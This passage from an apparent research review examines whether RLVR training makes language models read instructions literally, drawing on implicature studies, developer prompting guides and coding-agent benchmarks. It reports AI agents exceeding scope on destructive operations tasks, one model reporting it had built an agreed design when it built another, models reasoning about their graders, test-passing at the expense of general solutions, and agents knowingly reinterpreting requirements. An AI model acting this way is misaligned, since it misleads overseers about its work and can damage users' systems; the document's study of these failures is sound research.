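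Contrary to the prediction, reasoning reduced ordinary readings of "some" by less after reinforcement learning. In OLMo 3, the reduction was 32.1 points after preference tuning but only 2.6 points after the last reinforcement learning step. Reasoning had less effect as the model's default reading became stricter. The open model MiMo-7B showed a smaller change in the same direction, from a reduction of 60.3 points before reinforcement learning to 44.9 points after it.

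Models can also show this drop without an RLVR stage of their own. Two Llama models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 each lost 50.0 points on "some", about as much as Qwen3-32B, which went through reinforcement learning. RLVR may still have contributed indirectly, because DeepSeek trained R1 heavily with it and the Llama models may have copied R1's resulting style of reasoning. But imitation doesn't always make a model read words more strictly by default. Without reasoning, a Qwen model that learned from R1's traces chose the ordinary reading of "some" 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for its base model.

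Kou and colleagues call the result for this hypothesis mixed. The claim that RLVR produces the strict reading is poorly supported, since models can acquire that reading without RLVR and can keep the ordinary reading after it. A weaker claim remains plausible, which is that RLVR can make the default reading stricter in a model that has already had other training.

The outcomes of all their main predictions were:

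| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning produces more default implicatures | It produced fewer in 30 of 40 open models | Not supported |
| Reasoning cancels default implicatures | True for "some" and "or" in Qwen3, but Qwen3-14B's combined score rose by 0.5 points | Partly supported |
| Reasoning makes small models stricter and large ones less strict | Qwen3-32B lost 51.3 points on "some" | Not supported |
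| Reasoning helps with context-dependent implicatures while cancelling default ones | Qwen3-8B gained 10.7 points on figurative language and lost 28.2 on "some" | Supported |
| Reasoning cancels "not all" whether or not the speaker knows all the facts | In gpt-oss-120b, the gap between informed and uninformed speakers shrank from 84.0 to 62.5 points | Supported in one model |
| Asking whether an interpretation is true makes reasoning reject both kinds of implicature | The group did not run this test | Not tested |
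| RLVR installs the strict reading | The default became stricter at that stage in two of three families, but OLMo 3's cost of reasoning shrank from 32.1 to 2.6 points | Mixed |
| Unrelated text before the question makes models stricter | Ordinary readings fell from 22.6% to 14.2% in Qwen3-8B but rose from 14.5% to 20.9% in Qwen3-14B | Not supported |
| Models are strictest about the same scales as people | The group did not run this test | Not tested |
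| An opening sentence about intent restores at least half of the lost ordinary readings | It restored 12.8 of 29.5 points in Qwen3-8B | Partly met |
| The strict reading emerges during reasoning, after words such as "technically" | It emerged during reasoning, but such words came before only 20.6% of the changes | First part supported, second part not |

### Strict and ordinary readings of "if"

"If" has a strict reading too. Suppose Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", and Paul doesn't mow it. Most people conclude that he didn't get the money, because they take "if" to mean "if and only if". In formal logic, Mary's sentence leaves open whether he got it. People interpret other conditionals differently. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" normally means that the pizza is there whether or not he is hungry.

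*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou et al., 2026) tested 25 models and 313 people on such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. People drew the expected conclusion more than 88% of the time for sentences like the lawn example and 57% of the time for those like the pizza example.

Twelve models followed the strict truth conditions: GPT-4o, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM-4.6, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro and Virtuoso Large. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, drew the expected conclusion from only 11.1% of the lawn sentences and 2.8% of the pizza sentences.

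Eight other models read nearly every "if" as "if and only if": GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 32B and Nemotron Nano 9B. This reading led to high scores on the lawn sentences and low scores on the pizza ones. Llama 3.3 scored 97.2% and 16.7% respectively, so its high score on the lawn sentences did not mean it was using context as people do. The remaining five models fitted neither pattern.

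Morosi and colleagues found no significant difference in average accuracy between reasoning models (64.8%) and ordinary ones (63.8%). Hybrid models, which can answer with or without reasoning, averaged 65.3%. But these averages also include control questions whose answers are stated in the context, and they don't show which kind of mistake a model makes.

The lists of models suggest a difference that the averages don't show. The study labels ten of the twelve strict models as reasoning or hybrid models, compared with three of the eight that read "if" as "if and only if". One of those three is GPT-4o mini, which has no separate reasoning stage. This pattern fits Kou's results, but it is weak evidence that reasoning or RLVR causes strictness, because the strict models also tend to be larger and more capable, and GPT-4o was strict without a reasoning stage.

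The test's wording may also have encouraged strict answers. The question was whether Paul got the money "based on what Mary says", and a careful reader could fairly reply that her words don't settle it.

### Training models to look beyond the words

Some researchers have trained models specifically to infer what people think or mean. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of RLVR. It studies theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions. In one of its stories, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within reach, and Grant moves them away. The model must work out how Matthew feels, which the story never states, and a program compares the model's answer with the correct one.

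Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using GRPO and giving one point for the correct answer and one for the required format. Accuracy on a set of written stories rose from 46.4% to 89.1%, compared with 83.1% after supervised training on the same material. RLVR's lead was larger, about 10 points, on questions about what one character thinks another believes. The skill also carried over to a different set of conversations, where accuracy rose from 67.5% to 70.4% after RLVR but fell to 56.8% after supervised training.

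This is the clearest evidence in this area that a verifier can reward a model for inferring more than the words state. Reasoning also helped, since the same training without a reasoning step reached only 78.7% on the stories.

Zhong and colleagues also show that such training can easily go wrong. Four of the eight datasets they examined had shortcuts. In one, a model could correctly answer up to 99% of the hardest questions by naming the place where an object was when a certain character left the scene. After RLVR on another dataset with shortcuts, a model's accuracy on that dataset rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, but its accuracy on a different dataset fell from 43.6% to 35.3%.

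A second project, *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trained models to reason about why a speaker chose these words and not others, and what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. Each model wrote its own practice questions, discarded the worst half, and learned from its own reasoning about the rest before further training with reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on three tests of implied meaning rose by 5.37 points in Qwen3-8B and 5.50 points in Qwen3-14B, and the larger model came within a point of human performance on each test. On one of the tests, errors from overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15. The models' mathematics scores hardly changed.

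Reinforcement learning contributed little of this gain. Across three runs of Qwen3-14B, average accuracy rose from 78.7% before training to 83.0% after the supervised stage and 83.6% after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning was also not RLVR, because the reward for a correct answer was based on the model's own judgment rather than a program's check.

The benefit extended to default implicatures. Kou and colleagues found that, with reasoning on, the smaller trained model chose the ordinary reading of "some" 19.2% of the time, whereas the original Qwen3-8B never did. The strict reading that comes with reasoning is therefore at least partly reversible.

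In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, to interpret indirect answers. For example, answering "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" means an emphatic yes. The training did not use reinforcement learning with a verifier. Some training examples gave only the correct interpretation, while others also explained it. Adding explanations improved performance by an average of 11.12 points, and by 16.10 points on kinds of tasks not included in the training.

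Individual results varied widely around those averages. The improvement was 37.5 points for one Llama model, partly because training without explanations had made that model worse than it was before any training. Gemma 2 got 4.3 points worse when preference tuning included explanations. The results show that even small models can learn to interpret indirect answers, but they have little bearing on what RLVR does.

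### From "some" to a work instruction

In a workplace example from Kou and colleagues, an assistant is told that "some of the tests failed". With reasoning on, it will more often accept that all of them may have failed. If the assistant can run the tests, this may do no harm and might even help, because it will be ready for either result. The literal reading matters more when the assistant can't check. If a manager writes that some of the invoices have gone out and asks what to do next, a helpful assistant should realize that others probably haven't.

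How a model reads "some" is a poor guide to how it reads most work instructions, though. In the signup example, no word in the request implies by default that the login form needs validation too, so the model has to infer it from the website and the purpose of the change. Understanding figurative language and indirect answers is closer to this kind of inference, and reasoning usually helped with those. With reasoning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on indirect answers rose by 26 points, although its results on "some" alone would suggest that reasoning makes it worse at understanding people.

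Reasoning also made most of the models that Li and colleagues tested worse at following stated constraints, so a model that reads words strictly doesn't necessarily follow instructions either.

A model that scores well on indirect answers may not interpret users' requests as well when it has a task to carry out. The test questions make it clear that there is something to interpret, and most of them offer a choice of answers. A user's request does neither, so the model must first notice that something is missing. Kou and colleagues also collected free-form answers, but the models they used as raters did not agree well enough with human experts to score them reliably. None of these studies gave a model a task to carry out and compared its actions with its reading of "some".

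Sometimes the two readings lead to the same action. An agent told "If the tests pass, deploy the release" should not deploy when the tests fail, even if it reads "if" strictly, because nobody has told it to deploy in that case. The difference matters more for "Call the client or send an email". An agent that reads "or" strictly could do both, and the client would get the same news twice.

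## What developers report about the models they have released

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish checkpoints of their commercial models, but they do publish guides for programmers on how each new model behaves and how to adapt prompts written for the previous one. These guides mostly concern behaviour (a), how far a model goes beyond what the user asked for. Their descriptions deserve some weight because the companies see how their models perform for many customers. However, the guides are product documentation and contain almost no measurements of literalness.

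### From GPT-4.1 to Opus 4.6

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it had trained to follow instructions more literally than earlier models, which inferred intent. But an example in OpenAI's guide to the model shows it inferring intent too. OpenAI gave the model a long system prompt about fixing software on its own, followed by a bug report that consisted of one misspelt word, "Typerror". The model replied that this was too vague to start debugging, but it also inferred that the user probably meant Python's `TypeError` and began looking through the project's files for an error log. The system prompt had told it to keep going until it solved the problem, so it may have interpreted the bug report generously because it was following that instruction closely.

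Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025. It wrote in a guide that it had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who liked the older models' habit of going "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. In the same guide, Anthropic warned about behaviour (d), saying that leading models sometimes focus on making tests pass at the expense of a general solution, but it did not connect this to the more precise instruction-following.

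Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* later described the Claude 4.5 models as "more precise", and its *Get the most from Claude Opus 4.6* used similar words for the next Opus. Yet in the current edition of *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic warns that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. So a model can get better at carrying out stated instructions and still do more than the user asked.

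OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, Singh and Okcular (2025) listed "less drift from user intent" as part of the model's stronger adherence to instructions, whereas the GPT-4.1 guide had contrasted following instructions literally with inferring intent. They also warned that GPT-5.2 might write more code than a minimal interface design called for.

### Literal and less literal models in 2026

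When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the model took instructions literally, whereas earlier models interpreted them loosely or skipped parts of them. A model that skips the fourth of six instructions has left it undone rather than interpreted it loosely, so part of what Anthropic calls taking instructions literally is reliably carrying out all of them.

The same month, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* described GPT-5.5 as reading prompts in "a literal and thorough manner", but also as good at turning a product's intent into concrete next steps. OpenAI adds that detailed procedures left over from older prompts can make answers overly mechanical. These statements are compatible if GPT-5.5 follows a procedure closely when the prompt contains one and devises its own when the prompt gives only a goal. How literal the model seems would then depend partly on how much the user spells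 out.

The most explicit statement concerns Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user didn't make. If someone asks for a new format in the first section of a document, the other sections keep their old format. Given the earlier signup request, the model would presumably leave the login form alone. Anthropic presents this as an advantage for programmers who want predictable behaviour, such as when extracting data from documents in a fixed structure.

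The guide also gives an example from code review, where many companies tell the model to report only serious problems. Given that instruction, Opus 4.8 may investigate the code as thoroughly as its predecessors and find the bugs, but leave out those it considers minor. A test that counts reported bugs could then show a decline even if the model had become better at finding them.

Another example comes from web design, where Opus 4.8 favours cream backgrounds. When a user tells it not to use cream, it tends to switch to another palette and use that every time. Anthropic describes this as a persistent default rather than as literalness, but the user still gets what they literally asked for without the variety they presumably wanted.

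Anthropic reports in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* that the model, released in June 2026, handles ambiguous requests better than Opus 4.8 and occasionally takes actions nobody asked for, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Claude makes its best guess at what the user wants when a prompt leaves a decision open. But Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 stays in scope on spreadsheets, slides and financial analysis.

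Claude Sonnet 5 followed at the end of June, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* repeats the Opus 4.8 paragraph on literalness almost word for word. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 and found the same behaviour or reused a paragraph that seemed close enough.

Opus 5 came out in July, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls it "thoughtful and proactive". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says this can be unwelcome, because the model can add steps that nobody requested or apply its own judgment about what the task should be. But if a review prompt asks only for serious bugs, Opus 5 may take that literally and report less. Apparently, it can follow a stated limit literally while treating the task as larger than the user described.

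Anthropic also reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it removed over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. For example, it replaced an instruction to write no comments in code by default with one to match the comments and style of the surrounding code. Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding tests, which it attributes to newer models' better judgment. Part of any difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in Claude Code may therefore come from the shorter prompt.

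There is less evidence about Anthropic's newest models. The current overview of Anthropic's guides lists literal instruction-following as a topic only for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The topics for Claude Fable 5.2 include approvals and finishing long tasks, and those for Sonnet 5.5 include initiative and scope, but these headings don't show whether the models do more or less than users ask. Most entries cover only differences from an earlier model, so a missing topic could mean that the literalness went away or stayed the same.

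According to OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. This differs from a literal reading because the model addresses the ambiguity, and from an interpretive reading because it doesn't act on its guess. In the signup example, it might propose validating the login form too, then wait for the user to agree.

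Astra's habit of checking with the user counts against 1a3orn's argument that training without real users teaches models to carry on without asking. It doesn't refute the argument, because another stage of training could have taught Astra to check. OpenAI treats the habit as a nuisance in long unsupervised tasks and supplies wording to suppress it.

### Does the sequence fit the hypothesis?

| Release | Model | Reported signs of literal or narrow reading | Reported signs of broad or interpretive reading |
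| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Follows instructions more literally | None |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | Goes "above and beyond" less often | None |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Follow instructions more precisely | Add unrequested files and abstractions |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Adheres more closely to instructions | May write more code than the design needs |
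| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Takes instructions literally | None |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Reads prompts literally and thoroughly | Turns a goal into its own steps |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Does not extend instructions or infer requests | None |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Stays in scope on office work | Takes occasional unrequested actions |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Same description as Opus 4.8 | None |
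| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | May apply a reporting limit literally | Can expand the task |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | None | None; may wait for confirmation when intent is unclear |

By the end of 2025, Karpathy was already calling RLVR a major new stage of training, but the later models in the table still show signs of reading instructions broadly. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Opus 5, which both came after Opus 4.8, as more inclined to do things that nobody requested. These signs should have disappeared if released models became steadily more literal as developers used more RLVR.

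The sequence also starts with a plainly literal model, GPT-4.1, that doesn't reason before answering, so long reasoning can't be the only cause.

The sequence of releases is still a weak test of whether RLVR makes models follow instructions more literally. Nobody outside the companies knows how much RLVR each model received. Release order may not match training order, since Fable 5 came out only weeks after Opus 4.8 and Anthropic probably worked on both at the same time. Other training may also have undone an effect of RLVR in some models. But the sequence does count against the simpler claim that released models have changed steadily in one direction.

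Capability might explain some of the differences, because a more capable model should be better at guessing what people want. Fable 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5 belongs to a less capable class than either Opus or Fable. But capability alone doesn't predict which models read prompts literally, since Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as doing so even though it was the company's most capable generally available model when it came out.

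Deliberate training fits the earlier models better, since OpenAI and Anthropic say they trained GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, respectively, to follow instructions precisely. Neither company explains how, so the training may have included IF-RLVR. Anthropic calls it interesting that Opus 4.7's better instruction-following makes some old prompts misfire. This seems to describe a side effect of deliberately improving instruction-following, not of training on mathematics and code.

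None of these guides reports a controlled comparison, such as running the old and new models on the same underspecified requests and counting how often each did more than the request literally stated. The guides also use different baselines. Anthropic compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 5 with earlier Opus models, so "more literal" in one guide can't be compared directly with "can expand the scope" in another.

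The guides may also omit changes that broke nobody's prompts, because companies write them to help customers whose existing prompts stop working. Companies revise the guides after release, too. The Opus 4.8 guide now mentions Opus 5.5, so its wording may differ from what Anthropic published in May.

### Why low effort might make a model more literal

Anthropic's models have an effort setting that changes how many tokens the model uses, trading quality against speed and cost. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is literal "particularly at lower effort levels", where it does only what the user asked for, and says the same of Sonnet 5. It warns that Fable 5 is more likely at high effort to tidy or restructure code unasked and to explain more than the task needs. In all three models, more effort goes with a broader interpretation of the task.

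Kou and colleagues found that reasoning made most open models read "some" or "or" more strictly. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's remark, which is about scope, behaviour (a), because Kou and colleagues tested the meaning of words, behaviour (b). With more time to think, the same model might decide that "some" is compatible with "all" and also notice that the login form has the same flaw as the signup form.

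The effort setting also changes how much a model uses its tools. Opus 4.8 uses them much more at high effort, for example when searching code, and it doesn't use its separate thinking mode at any effort level unless the programmer turns that on. At low effort, it might never open the file that contains the login form, or it might see the flaw and leave it because fixing it would use more tokens. In either case it would be limiting its work, and it might still understand the request perfectly well. A quick check would be to ask it afterwards whether the user would have wanted the login form validated as well. If it answered yes, it could evidently infer the wish but had not acted on it.

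If this pattern holds for other models, it poses a problem for the hypothesis. If RLVR lengthens a model's reasoning, and doing more work before answering broadens the model's scope, then RLVR would make models less literal in sense (a). But developers also have to train a model to respect its effort setting, and they may do this by rewarding brevity at low settings. That training could narrow the model's scope at low effort, regardless of its other training.

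### Users' reactions to Opus 4.7

In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the AI blogger thezvi collected users' reactions to the model, many of them from social media. Several people found it too literal, and one complained that it usually didn't consider the broader context. Another had the same first impression but came to prefer it to Opus 4.6 after changing the system prompt, partly by adding a section on inferring the user's intent.

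Others had the opposite complaint. One user found that Opus 4.7 was more likely than Opus 4.6 to ignore explicit instructions in long sessions. A commenter on the post had agreed with the model on one of two designs, after which it built the other and reported that it had built the one they agreed on. (The commenter later decided that the model's choice was better.)

These complaints are anecdotes from people who felt strongly enough to post. The launch had bugs, and many users still had prompts written for older models. Anthropic had also stopped letting users set a fixed thinking budget, which left the amount of thinking up to the model and annoyed many of them. We can't infer much about training from these complaints, but they don't suggest that the model reliably follows instructions literally.

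### What the companies disclose about training

None of these guides attributes a model's literalness to RLVR. OpenAI comes closest to describing the training when it says it gave GPT-4.1 a diverse range of "agentic problem-solving trajectories", meaning records of multi-step work with tools. The hypothesis is about training in which a program grades the work, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that happened here or whether the model learned by imitating the records.

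Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the long safety report that accompanied the model's release, has a section on training that describes where the text came from and how Anthropic filtered it. The section summarises everything after that stage as "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", which aimed to make the model's behaviour fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the values it wants Claude to have. A separate passage mentions paid workers who help by choosing between outputs. The training section doesn't mention RLVR or give the share of training that used automatic grading, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 had more RLVR than Opus 4.7.

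In the card's summary, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. The company found only modest effects on the model's behaviour but considers the trend worth watching. A model might well pick up this habit from extensive training on graded tasks, and the habit could encourage it to try to pass the check rather than achieve the task's purpose, which is behaviour (d). The habit wouldn't explain why the same model formats only the first section of a document, unless the model had learned to expect a grader that penalizes changes to other sections.

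## How coding agents handle incomplete instructions

Developers train coding agents heavily on tasks with automatic tests. If that training made models literal in general, agents should do only what an instruction says, even when it leaves something out. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this by giving agents incomplete instructions. None compares a model before and after RLVR, so they can't show what causes an agent's behaviour, but they can show whether heavily trained agents behave as the hypothesis predicts.

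When instructions are incomplete, a coding agent can fail to infer an unstated wish, infer the wrong one, or infer the right one and still not act on it. Only the first failure fits what people usually mean by a literal model, because the second involves going beyond the user's words and the third isn't a failure to understand them.

### Guessing when the target is unclear

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduces UnderSpecBench, which has 69 families of tasks from the daily running of software systems, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction for the same system and correct action. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). For example, an instruction might name the branch to delete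 or just refer to "the old one" when several branches are old.

The agents worked without having to ask for permission, and a program compared the system before and after each run. A run is a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. It has a wrong target if the agent changed something else, and excess scope if the agent's action was broader or more destructive than necessary. One run can have both faults. The table gives percentages of all runs, with the harness (the program that gives a model its tools) before each model:

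| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope | Either fault | Asked a question instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
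| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

The paper's headline figure is higher, at 55.8 to 67.8%, because it counts only runs in which the agent acted.

A strictly literal agent can't carry out an order to delete "the old one" when several items match that description, so it should stop or ask. DeepSeek-V4 acted in 83.0% of runs and hardly ever asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked far more often, so not all agents guess as readily as DeepSeek-V4. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex as in OpenCode, so the harness also affects how often an agent asks.

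The agents were not good at guessing which target an instruction meant. Among runs in which they acted, the share that succeeded safely fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target precisely to 8.6% when it was vaguest about the target. Vague wording about the action reduced safe successes less, probably because an agent that knows the target can often work out what to do with it. The agents acted about as often when the possible damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%). An agent attending carefully to what people intend would presumably hesitate more before changing a system that many others depend on.

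Excess scope is more direct evidence against literalism. When the instruction named the target precisely, the agents that acted changed a wrong target in 9.6% of runs but exceeded their scope in 31.4%. So in at least 21.8% of these runs, they exceeded their scope without changing a wrong target, which is the opposite of behaviour (a). Some of these excesses may have come from clumsiness rather than a generous reading of the request. The highest rates, 59.8% and 77.2%, came from tasks involving shared settings such as traffic routing, where an agent can easily affect more than it meant to.

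The paper suggests that rewards for completing tasks encourage this readiness to act. If so, training on verifiable tasks could make agents overstep, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they will do too little. But the experiment didn't vary the training, and two of the three models it tested are small and may behave differently from the leading ones.

### Settling on one wrong reading

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that models often resolve an ambiguity the same way on different attempts, although a model that noticed the ambiguity might be expected to vary. They had three models write short Python functions, ten times for each description, and ran the functions to see whether they behaved the same way.

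One task description asked for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. GPT-4.1 mini produced the same wrong behaviour in all ten attempts on 11.1% of tasks when given the original descriptions from MBPP, a set of beginners' programming problems. The share rose to 23.0% with ambiguous versions of the descriptions, 32.3% with versions missing a requirement and 49.7% with contradictory versions.

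A function counted as "wrong" if it failed the original tests, which is a harsh standard. Few people would guess that "maximum value" excludes decimals. If a description omits a requirement, a function that does exactly what the remaining words say also counts as wrong, so some of these failures may be literal readings. The results are better evidence that models give little sign of doubt. Some tools ask the user a question only when a model's attempts disagree, so they won't ask when the model makes the same mistake every time.

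### Missing what the project shows

The best evidence that agents fail to infer unstated requirements comes from a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, which includes the task about retrying payments. Each of its 64 tasks has five true requirements. The user's first instruction states none of them in 39% of tasks and at most two in the others, but the agent can discover the remaining requirements from the code, the records or its own experiments.

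Eight leading models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a full specification. Most failures came from poor use of evidence rather than poor programming. Agents fixed the case the user had reported but missed the general rule behind it, which matches behaviour (a). In other cases, they never opened the record that would have settled the question, or ignored evidence that their own test runs had printed.

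The gap is a poor measure of literalness, though, because a partial instruction also makes the task harder, since the agent has to investigate the project before it knows what to build. The earlier comparison of system prompts is more informative. Even the models told to treat the instruction as evidence did worse than with full information, so part of the shortfall remains when an agent tries to look beyond the words, and that part isn't due to a habit of reading instructions literally.

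In real work, users often give agents incomplete instructions. Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions between users and agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. It would presumably have had to ask about the rest.

Agents overstep on UnderSpecBench but do too little here, possibly because the instructions are incomplete in different ways. An agent can't delete "the old one" without choosing something to delete, so it fills in the missing detail. But it can build a payment retry exactly as requested without noticing that customers will pay twice. If so, agents tend to fill in missing details only when they can't proceed without them, and neither "literal" nor "interpretive" describes them well.

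### Asking questions and using the answers

In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recover missing requirements by asking questions. They wrote a detailed requirements document, averaging 6,764 tokens, for each of 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. The agent had to build the software from a vague request averaging 276 tokens, but it could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user could reply only from prepared answers, so it could not invent new requirements.

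The six models recovered between 44.3% and 73.7% of the hidden constraints. This shows that agents go beyond the stated request when they have someone to ask. It doesn't show how often they would try to ask if the setup hadn't offered them the chance.

Recovering a constraint did not guarantee that an agent would meet it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tests, 38.2%, after recovering 69.6% of the constraints. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the constraints, 73.7%, but passed 37.2% of the tests.

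Peng and colleagues also varied how much the agents knew at the start on 50 of the smaller projects. They compared results from three increasingly detailed versions of the request, from the vaguest version with every available answer attached, and from the full requirements document. The full document gave the best results for four of the six models, but results did not always improve with each added level of detail. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 all did worse with the vaguest request and its attached answers than with the full document. With the answers attached, the agents did not need to infer missing details or ask about them, so the remaining difficulty was combining scattered answers and building from them.

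Two further experiments with GLM-5.1 support this. Raising the limit from 16 questions to 24 helped the model recover more constraints, but its pass rate fell from 37.4% to 34.4%. Giving it example tests as runnable files raised the pass rate to 61.8%, even though it recovered slightly fewer constraints. The model could have obtained the same examples by asking, but having them as files let it check its work as it went.

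*Asking What Matters* also found that asking more questions often didn't improve results or made them worse. Its model, trained with rewards for useful and answerable questions, matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.80% while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Reinforcement learning can apparently teach a model to ask good questions if the reward depends on what the model learns from the answers.

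*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) more carefully separates understanding what a client wants from building it. It adapts 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent first questions a simulated client. Then one copy of the agent builds the software, and another answers questions about what the client wants. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on the questions and delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and 63%.

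The gap between agents' scores on understanding requirements and on completing jobs is not evidence that they fail to carry out requirements they understand. A job passes only if all its tests pass, and each job has about five questions on its requirements. If a model had an independent 87.5% chance of understanding each of five requirements, it would understand all five only 51% of the time. Across the nine models tested, those that understood the requirements better also tended to build better software.

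*AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that agents would complete more tasks if they received all the information they asked for, but would break constraints almost as often as they do now.

### Knowing the requirement and settling for less

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a clearer case of an agent knowing what to do and not doing it. In specification satisficing, an agent considers a solution that meets a requirement, then chooses one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The name comes from the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing a good enough option.

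The main example involves cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into structured objects. The task was to let a conversion partly succeed, keeping the fields that convert correctly even if others fail. A method called `refine` should then repair the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted correctly.

The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement. But a failed field that the new data didn't cover would then lose its original error message. The agent chose to keep that message, though the task didn't ask for it, by merging the new data with the whole original input. This meant that new data could overwrite fields that were already correct. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable",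 and reinterpreted "preserving" to mean only that the fields would still exist. Its code failed two of the 69 tests.

A literal reading would have produced the right program here. The agent read the instructions too loosely because it was trying to provide something it thought would be useful. A general trend towards literal reading should make this kind of failure rarer.

To measure how common satisficing is, Wang and Zhang ran agents on the 113 long programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. Just before each agent started coding, they interrupted it and asked where it had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from what the task stated. GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one case on 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 105. The most common reason in Luna's reports was that the requirement could mean something else. In DeepSeek's, it was that some situation covered by the requirement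 would never arise.

These numbers are probably too high as a measure of actual failures. The question prompts the agent to find such cases, and the count includes cases where the agent was still undecided. Two AI models sorted the reports, and a person checked only the ones the models disagreed on. The reports also describe plans, not finished code.

The remedy, SatisFix, is more convincing evidence that the effect is real. Its first message, supposedly from the maintainers of the task description, asks the agent what might need revising, so the agent can report a departure from the description without admitting a mistake. A second message reveals that the maintainers didn't send the first one and that the task hasn't changed. It then asks the agent to list alternatives to each reported choice and plan how to check them against the description. The agent then makes its final choices and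 writes the code.

Over four runs, this raised Luna's success rate from 44.25% to 50.22% and DeepSeek's from 53.32% to 57.08%. Asking Luna to review its own work in the usual ways helped by at most 2 points. Nearly all of Luna's gain came from tasks on which it had reported satisficing, where its success rate rose from 47.1% to 55.7%. On the other tasks, it rose from 40.9% to 42.3%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers left out the adviser role and asked directly, although they tested that version only once.

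Agents also leave faults in place after someone has pointed them out. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents add features to existing AI agents and gave the coding agents feedback on a few example cases. In eight of ten runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the finished version still violated a requirement named in the feedback. This is weaker evidence than the cattrs example that agents choose to leave faults in place, because the model may have tried to fix the fault and failed, whereas the agent in the cattrs example had already thought of a solution that would have worked.

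### When is an omission the agent's fault?

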